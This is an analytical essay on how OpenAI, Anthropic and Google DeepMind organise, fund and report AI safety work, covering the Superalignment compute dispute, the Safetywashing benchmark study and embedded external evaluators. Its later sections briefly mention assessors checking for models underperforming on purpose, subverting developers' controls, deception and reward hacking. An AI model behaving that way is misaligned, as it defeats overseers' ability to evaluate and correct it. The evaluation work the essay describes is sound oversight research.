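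Chen's reason is plausible. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before release can do little except ask for a delay, whereas one involved during training can change the data or the rewards. The sycophancy episode is a good example of a problem that was easier to fix early. But a manager responsible for both research and safety has to settle any conflict between them, and a separate head of safety could at least have taken the disagreement to someone else. Such conflicts will presumably become more common as release cycles get shorter.

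Glaese's background makes the change harder to interpret. The reporting line could mean that research has absorbed safety, or that the head of alignment has gained authority over safety and part of research. Comparing how often safety staff changed or delayed releases before and after the change would settle the question, but OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders do this.

Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led safety systems since 2024. His job also combined kinds of work that critics tend to separate. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, says it included model alignment, rewards based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Rewards based on written rules go directly into products, while tests for dangerous capabilities mainly inform release decisions. Moving his whole organisation under Glaese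 did not by itself shift anyone from one kind of work to the other.

Stan also counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. The repetition suggests that the company consistently prefers to integrate safety with research but hasn't found an arrangement that lasts.

#### The dispute over Preparedness

A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied it, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Engadget first repeated the report in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), then apologised after the denial and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

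Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that both accounts agree on the arrangement itself, in which senior staff were each responsible for one area of risk, such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these people reported to Jain. Whether they still count as a team depends partly on the definition. After an earlier head of Preparedness left in 2025, a company spokesperson had already described the work as distributed across several teams concerned with capabilities, evaluations and safety measures.

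Constantin thought that no single team below Jain still looked at all the catastrophic risks together. That could be a loss if, for instance, a model's skill at hacking makes another danger worse. But nobody appears to have lost a job, and the specialists were still testing for dangerous capabilities, so the change is weak evidence of a move towards product tuning.

The original reports described the change to OpenAI's safety organisation as part of "streamlining" before the company sold shares to the public. Altman had asked employees to drop side projects and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI had closed its video generator, Sora, under the same policy. If that was the reason for the change, commercial pressure directly affected the safety organisation, but the pressure came from a stock market listing and had no particular connection with RLHF.

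#### Departures in the middle of 2026

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed other departures besides those of Heidecke and Achiam, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. In October OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

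OpenAI's second-in-command, its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer left at about the same time as the safety staff on this list. Axios attributed the wider turnover mainly to a change of strategy, with co-founder Greg Brockman assembling new leaders to win business customers from Anthropic. One source called it an overdue clearing out of underperforming managers. When a company replaces a large part of its leadership, some heads of safety will be among those who leave. OpenAI has not published departure rates for safety staff and other employees, so the list does not establish that safety staff were more likely to leave.

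None of the people who left in 2026 gave a public explanation as specific as Leike's. Their departures are therefore weaker evidence against OpenAI than you might expect from their number, at least until more of them explain why they left.

Some influence also moved outside the staff. Christiano, who had run the language-model alignment team, joined the board and its Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the company that sells the products. This gave Christiano a part in overseeing the whole business, but no staff of his own working on the models.

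### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Its chief executive, Amodei, was OpenAI's safety lead, according to Tech Brew, and took more than 200 pages of notes there. The New Yorker later drew on those notes for an investigation alleging that commercial pressure had weakened OpenAI's commitment to safety. The notes are a valuable record from the time, but Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so they can't be treated as a neutral account of why the founders left.

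After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Leike built up the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. Its listed subjects are scalable oversight, learning from weaker supervisors, resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and the automation of alignment research. Apart from jailbreak resistance, this is close to the agenda of Superalignment, the team he had led at OpenAI, which closed in May 2024.

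Anthropic's interpretability researchers form a separate group, which helps explain why the company could publish so much on the subject while also training commercial models. A team with its own managers and research goals doesn't have to justify each project by what it contributes to the next release.

Still, a team can do product-related work that its name doesn't indicate. In January 2026 Andrea Vallone, who had founded a research team at OpenAI on how its models should behave, joined Leike's group. According to 苗, she works there on alignment and fine-tuning, and on shaping how Claude behaves in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic could use the results in its next model.

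Google DeepMind separates long-term alignment research from product safety more explicitly. Its AGI Safety and Alignment team, led by Rohin Shah, works on severe harms from more advanced AI, while Gemini Safety, in the same division, handles the safety training of current Gemini models. This gives the long-term researchers some protection from release deadlines. It also keeps them close to colleagues who can try their methods on a product, although the product team may not adopt them.

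| | Work on more advanced systems | Work on current models | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment teams within research; no Superalignment since 2024 | Safety Systems | One vice president for research and safety |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science, with interpretability as a separate group | Partly within Alignment Science | Mixed within at least one team |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | Gemini Safety | Separate teams in one division |

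Selling a chatbot tuned with RLHF does not force a company to give up dedicated long-term alignment research, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have continued to do it. OpenAI's decision to close Superalignment must therefore have depended on something besides its successful product, such as its leaders' priorities or a shortage of computing power.

Comparing these three companies cannot show how much RLHF changed any of their teams, because all three adopted it and sell the results. Google DeepMind might have had a much larger long-term team if chatbots had never become a business, or it might have had less money for one. An organisation chart cannot show which is true, and it also leaves out computing power, the resource Leike complained about most. A company can keep a team's name and leader while giving it too little computing power, as OpenAI apparently did for part of Superalignment's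 existence.

Reporters have followed almost every change at OpenAI, often with the help of leaked memos and former employees, but Google's dispersal of safety staff by 2024 attracted much less attention. A company's structure may therefore look stable partly because outsiders have heard little about it.

The three companies are not independent cases, because researchers such as Irving, Amodei and Leike moved between them or left one to found another. If Anthropic's alignment team grew partly because OpenAI's shrank, the apparent success of one company and the failure of the other partly reflect the same people moving.

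## What companies count as safety

The size of a company's safety budget depends heavily on what the company counts as safety. A hypothetical company might spend 1,000 units a year on AI research and development, with 50 going to dedicated alignment research, 150 to feedback tuning (RLHF and its successors), and 800 to everything else, mostly pretraining. Of the 150 units for feedback tuning, 30 pay for teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid other harmful answers, and 120 pay for making it more helpful, accurate and pleasant to use.

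| What the company counts as safety | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated alignment research | 50 | 5% |
| The same, plus refusals and harm reduction | 80 | 8% |
| The same, plus all other feedback tuning | 200 | 20% |

Critics object to the 20% figure because the company would have paid for most of those 120 units anyway to please its customers. But the 5% figure leaves out refusal training, which might stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, and includes all of a dedicated alignment team's work, even when the results go into the next product.

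The choice of rule also affects the trend. Suppose the chatbot sells well and the company doubles its feedback tuning to 300 units but changes nothing else. If it counts all feedback tuning as safety, it could report that safety rose from 20% to about 30% of its budget, even though its alignment team got nothing extra. If it counts only dedicated alignment research, safety's share falls from 5% to about 4%.

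A spending target has the same weakness. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The imaginary company would have to move 283 units to reach a third under the narrowest rule, but only 133 under the broadest. It could probably find many of those 133 by relabelling work it already does on reliability and security.

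### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the following four years. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the last.

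These readings differ more than they seem to, because the promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that amount was 100 units a year and the company's total then doubled every year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
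| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The percentages are shares of the company's total computing power that year. At this growth rate, even on the most generous reading, the team has one-fortieth of the total by the end.

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn anonymously that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team still published its experiment on weak models supervising strong ones, but one source said the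 shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

OODA Loop similarly reported, citing a member of the team, that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. That person may have been one of Kahn's six sources, so the two reports may not be independent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation as finding that the team got 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. The summary doesn't specify whether that is a share of the 2023 amount or of the larger amount OpenAI had later. The figure would fit the last row of the table, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months, long before any final-year increase could have reached it.

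Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five thought it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman and then stopped running the team once Altman returned. The team had lost the only person with enough standing in the company to win arguments over computing power. If so, office politics explains much of the shortfall. A sixth source said the shortage had been there from the start, in which case OpenAI probably never budgeted for the promise in the way the public understood it. Neither account involves researchers moving to RLHF, though product teams may well have used some of the chips that Superalignment asked for.

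In a 2024 letter answering questions from US senators, OpenAI said it had committed the computing power to AI safety, and denied having promised it to Superalignment in particular. Dedicated work on superintelligence is a narrow category, but "AI safety" could include refusal training, testing before release, and perhaps much of the feedback tuning that makes a model more accurate. The imaginary company at the start of this section could keep a 20% promise of that sort without reallocating any computing power.

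Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already described a broader idea of safety when they replied to Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024. They wanted rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical approaches to making future models safe towards testing models in development. There are good reasons to prefer testing, and it is much easier to combine with building a product.

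The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI gave one long-term safety team far less than most people would have expected from its announcement. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI counted RLHF as safety work, because outsiders don't know what the company included in the 20%.

### Grades, laws and accounts

Outside assessors haven't filled the gap. The most detailed public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and three companies failed.

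None of the 37 indicators is named for spending, and the closest are "Technical AI Safety Research" and "Supporting External Safety Research". Both are in the existential safety area, which covers catastrophic loss of control. The current harms area includes four sets of safety benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score), along with privacy, watermarking, military use and incident handling. Feedback tuning can raise a model's scores on these benchmarks, so a company can use it to improve its grade without expanding its long-term research.

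| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Seven of the nine companies scored higher on current harms than on existential safety, and none scored lower. We would expect this if companies put most of their safety effort into how their existing products behave. A company could also spend heavily on controlling systems much more capable than people and still get a D, because the panel graded against absolute standards and nobody knows how to control such systems.

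The institute also concluded that executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements about safety that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on new laws. This is a different claim from the critics'. The institute's own positions on AI policy slightly affect its grades. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

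Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The best-known new laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework describes the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Neither law focuses on money, and a company could meet all these requirements without revealing how much it spends.

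Reuters reported that six companies agreed, under the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An agreement to form a safety team doesn't determine how large the team must be or whether its members may spend their time tuning chatbots. An auditor with access to the accounts could report the team's size and how its members spend their time, but only if someone asked for that information and the company let the auditor publish it.

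A company must disclose much more about its finances when it goes public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, is dated 26 October. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It therefore has more reason than most companies to itemise safety.

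EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.286 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, of which $8.945 billion went to computing power and infrastructure, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. The article gives no separate amount for safety. Accounts normally group costs by type, and an hour on a chip costs the same whether a researcher uses it for interpretability or to make Claude less wordy.

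At this scale, the definition of safety affects much larger sums. If safety had accounted for 5% of that six-month computing bill, it would have cost about $450 million. At 20%, it would have cost almost $1.8 billion. The total alone isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

A company may not want its safety spending to look large. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing downplayed both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the company wanted to present a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Investors may see spending that brings in no revenue as a drawback, while regulators, worried employees and the public may find it reassuring. A company that needs all of them has a motive to call the same feedback tuning product development in one document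 and safety work in another, though critics usually consider only the safety label.

The claim that companies count feedback tuning as safety spending is therefore unproven. Testing it would require an itemised budget that lists dedicated alignment research, refusal training and other feedback tuning separately, alongside the company's own safety total. The lack of such a budget also weakens one version of the critics' argument, that inflated safety figures satisfy people who might otherwise push for more long-term research. If companies don't publish a safety figure, those people would have to be reacting to how companies describe their work and their models.

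### Testing the tests

The evidence is better on how researchers and companies describe models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety benchmark scores rise simply because a model has become more capable. If a score does, a company can train a larger model, report the improvement and call it progress on safety.

Their method has three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
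2. They used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's total on that combination became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

The capability score of model i is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

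where B_ij is the model's rescaled score on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight that the analysis gives to that benchmark. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, for instance, and a large Mixtral model 4.85.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. If no two models tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

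where m is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order in both rankings, except that the top two change places. Two of the differences are then 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings −100%.

Ren and colleagues reversed the scoring of safety benchmarks where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

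| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in scalable oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in scalable oversight research | 77.7% |
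| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people wrote to defeat safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

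About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The pattern was much the same when the researchers compared safety scores with the amount of compute used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it. TruthfulQA's correlation with training compute was 83.1%.

Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows most clearly how a reasonable measure can mislead. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence a model expresses and what turns out to be true. A lower score is better. It is the sum of two parts:

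$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{average of } a(1-a)$$

A weak model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because its accuracy matches its confidence. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A stronger model that is right 95% of the time but always claims to be certain is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.05.

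Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while its calibration component alone had a correlation of 20.1%. They also found that chat models had about 11.5% more calibration error than base models, which have had only pretraining. A company could therefore report steadily improving Brier scores for successive models even if its post-training was making them worse at judging their own reliability.

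#### Is feedback tuning only capability?

Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are the most relevant tests to the argument about RLHF. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, which is nearly the same judgement that RLHF raters make. Ren and colleagues distrusted purely verbal arguments about alignment research, including the charge that it has become "business alignment", or satisfying people's preferences about summaries, code and similar tasks. They relied on the correlations instead, and concluded that tests like these two mostly measure capability.

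Their figures support that conclusion better for MT-Bench than for Chatbot Arena. They pointed out that pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark at that level is hardly a separate measure. Chatbot Arena is slightly below it, at 62.1%. It is fairer to compare the two with how closely capability benchmarks correlate with the capability score. That score accounts for 70.8% of the benchmarks' variation, so their typical correlation with it must be around 84%, the square root of 0.708. MT-Bench is close to that, while Chatbot Arena is well below it. Capability rank accounts for only about 39% of the variation in Chatbot Arena rank (0.621 squared), which leaves plenty of room for tuning to make a difference.

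The figures are also fairly imprecise. In a sample of 26 models, a correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value from about 30% to 80%, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because several models came from the same developers. The models also ranged from tiny to large. The leading companies' latest models are much closer in ability, so differences in tuning might explain more of their ranking.

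The companies with the most computing power may also be the best at post-training, in which case the correlation with capability would partly reflect better tuning. Ren and colleagues' figures for base models offer a rough check, since companies haven't tuned those on human feedback. MT-Bench's correlation was 64.2% for base models against 78.7% for chat models, and TruthfulQA's was 69.7% against 81.2%. So capability matters a great deal even without tuning, but tuning may account for some of the higher correlation among chat models.

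Researchers can isolate the effect of RLHF only by holding the underlying model constant. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a GPT-3 model of the same size, so size can't explain why raters strongly preferred InstructGPT. The preference might still reflect a gain in usefulness more than in safety, which is the critics' main point, but a correlation across different models can't show whether it does.

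Ren and colleagues recognize that researchers can hold the model constant, but doubt that people will keep doing it once a benchmark becomes popular, because training a better model is an easy way to raise the score. They cite research on image classifiers, where early measures corrected for general ability but later work moved away from them.

#### Scalable oversight under the same test

The paper is equally critical of scalable oversight, which many critics of RLHF want more research on. Scores on GPQA and QuALITY both correlate closely with capability, and Ren and colleagues argued that many methods developed with such datasets are repackaged ways of improving a model's answers.

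This seems too strong. GPQA is useful for research on oversight because most people can't check the answers to its questions, and its creators hoped it would help experts learn to get true answers from systems that know more than they do. In such an experiment, the important result is how often a person reaches the right answer with help from a model they can't simply trust. The correlation in the table concerns how often models answer correctly on their own. A better model would score higher, but that wouldn't show whether anyone can supervise it. The criticism is fair when a paper on scalable oversight reports only that a model got better at answering questions.

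The results can also support a rule that counts only work that improves safety more than greater capability would by itself. In the imaginary budget, the 30 units for refusals would mostly qualify, because more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. If 20 of the 50 units for dedicated alignment research went to experiments that only raised scores on tests like GPQA, those 20 would not qualify, and safety would total 60 units, or 6%. This rule can therefore count some of a product team's work as safety while excluding some of a dedicated alignment team's.

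Some improvements that the rule excludes are still valuable. A more truthful model is less likely to give someone bad medical advice, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training run. But Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should prioritize problems that persist or get worse as models improve, such as sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, because companies will probably solve much of the problems that shrink in the ordinary course of business. This is a measurable version of the argument that alignment researchers should leave RLHF to product teams.

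RLHF doesn't seem to fully explain sycophancy. Critics often blame feedback tuning, and the thumbs-up reward probably did contribute to the flattering version of GPT-4o. But more capable models were more inclined to repeat the user's view even without a chat model's post-training. The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy was almost the same in base models (−65.6%) as in chat models (−66.8%). These figures don't show whether tuning made models more sycophantic overall, since a ranking would look the same if every model became equally worse.

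### Correlation and intent

The word "safetywashing" is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how good its products are for the environment. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, while researchers disagree about what makes an AI system safe. Someone who thinks the main dangers are biased decisions and false information will sincerely count work on them as safety. A critic who thinks only about superintelligence may call the same work safetywashing.

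A high correlation also isn't evidence that anyone meant to mislead. It depends on the benchmark and the models tested, and would be the same if no company had ever publicized the score. The benchmark's creators may have had no way of knowing it would be high. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and thought some older robustness tests had probably measured something distinct in earlier models before becoming little more than tests of general performance.

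"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" describes three ways that safetywashing comes about. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators may report scores that make them look responsible. People also tend to treat research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. And researchers who apply for grants have a reason to describe capability work in terms of safety. Only the first necessarily involves a company's public image, and the other two could happen in a university department.

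The one example Ren and colleagues name from a company involves BBQ, a test of social bias. In its ambiguous version, a model might read about a grandfather and his grandson and be asked which of them is bad with phones. The text gives no information that would settle it, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. In the other version, the text includes the answer, so the question mainly tests reading. Scores on the reading version had a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous version. BBQ's creators had clearly presented the reading version as a point of comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported higher performance on it as a safety result.

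Ren and colleagues called this a mistake. It is a fair example of a company presenting an improvement in reading as an improvement in safety, but one case can't show how common the practice is, and this one has no particular connection with RLHF. OpenAI's early material on InstructGPT is closer to the critics' concern. The company introduced the tuned models as alignment research that had reached its product, and their better accuracy was both a selling point and a gain in safety. But the researchers also published the weak results on bias and the models' obedience to harmful instructions, which a company would not do if its only aim were to look safe.

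Evidence of intent would have to come from what companies choose to report. Someone could list every safety benchmark a company ran on its last ten models and compare the scores it published at launch with those it left out. If the company regularly published the scores that rise with capability and omitted those that fall, such as sycophancy, carelessness would be a much less likely explanation. Outsiders can list only the published scores, because they don't see the tests a company ran and kept to itself.

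## What influence, funding and access alignment researchers gained

Alignment researchers have gained money, access and influence since 2022, but little of the evidence connects these gains to RLHF. Companies' grants to outside researchers have generally been smaller than philanthropists' grants. Outside evaluators got much of their access after security incidents. The staff who pushed companies to change course in 2026 had power mainly because top machine learning researchers of all kinds were scarce.

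The defenders' argument has four steps: RLHF sold products, companies therefore needed alignment staff, those staff gained bargaining power, and they used it to win a grant, a permission or a decision. A gain counts in RLHF's favour only if all four steps hold. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41%. The first step is fairly well supported, since tuned models were clearly preferred on customers' prompts, although companies would probably have sold chatbots without RLHF too. Support for the later steps varies a lot from one gain to the next.

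### Grants and fellowships

In December 2023, five months after launching its Superalignment team, OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, to offer $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The grants covered subjects including interpretability and scalable oversight, which critics say RLHF crowded out.

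| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | General support for OpenAI |
| October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists | Over $10 million | A fund for outside safety research, mainly on testing models |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, with Schmidt | $10 million | Superalignment grants |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | Technical safety research |
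| February 2026 | OpenAI | $7.5 million | The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute |

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded mainly by a co-founder of Facebook. Its 2025 call for proposals alone was worth more than the three company contributions in the table combined, even counting all the philanthropists' money in the two 2023 programmes as company money. The company contributions are also tiny compared with what AI developers spend on their models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of more than $7.5 million on computing and infrastructure every four hours.

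Anthropic also runs a fellowship that pays people from outside the company to do safety research for about four months, with mentoring from people who work on frontier models. It recently offered $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow in total, which is generous for a junior researcher. Unlike an ordinary grant, the fellowship also lets Anthropic see how good researchers are before it hires them.

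The Superalignment grants come closest to fitting the causal chain that RLHF's defenders describe. InstructGPT's success may well have helped Jan Leike get a budget. But his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had co-founded OpenAI and could probably have got $10 million for a subject he cared about without RLHF. The influence was also brief, because OpenAI closed the team five months after announcing the grants.

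The 2017 grant suggests that safety researchers did not need a commercial success to be heard. Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI, gave OpenAI $30 million that year and got a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director. The first modern RLHF paper came out the same year, and the method had no customers yet. The companies' joint fund of October 2023 also has an explanation other than RLHF's success. They announced it a week before the British government's summit on AI safety, when they had an obvious political reason to look generous.

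Companies fund alignment research more by employing people than by giving grants. The 2025 headcount listed 85 safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If each earned only the $350,000 that Ryan Kidd estimated for a junior engineer, their pay came to about $30 million a year, excluding computing costs. Chatbot revenue helps pay for this gain in funding, but the gain can be credited to RLHF only if the companies hired these people because tuning sold products. At Anthropic, at least, the safety team existed before the company had a product, Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

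### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Access has changed more than funding, and most of the change is recent. In November 2025, OpenAI still reviewed what outside assessors published. Its contracts required written approval before publication and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, according to extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). By default, assessors worked with models that OpenAI meant to release. Some got further access, including to versions with fewer safeguards and to the raw text of a model's reasoning, which can reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI offered to pay all the assessors, though some declined payment.

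A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) said afterward that it expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report, so the review apparently led the company to rewrite some of its argument.

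In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees desks, company equipment, internal tools and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information it set beforehand, but it decides what falls within them.

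The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the information could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and described what was missing, but outsiders could not check much of its judgement.

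The access was still worth having, because without it nobody outside Anthropic would have learned how close the company's private estimate of its AI speedup was to the number it had publicly ruled out. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of that claim, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

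Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic involved about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews, with no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. The work began on 12 August, so Anthropic had given METR access before it publicly promised stronger outside assessment in September.

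### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators at OpenAI would also get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

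Their tasks are close to core alignment research. Apollo will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice if it did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed the extra interpretability research.

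The published terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
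| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto over findings | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI has not released |

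According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will study at least one internal model but can publish results only on released ones. This last restriction is severe because a model may be most dangerous before release, when the company already uses it for its own work, and Transluce will not be able to discuss that period publicly. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it harder for OpenAI to be evasive in the second round of negotiations.

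In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

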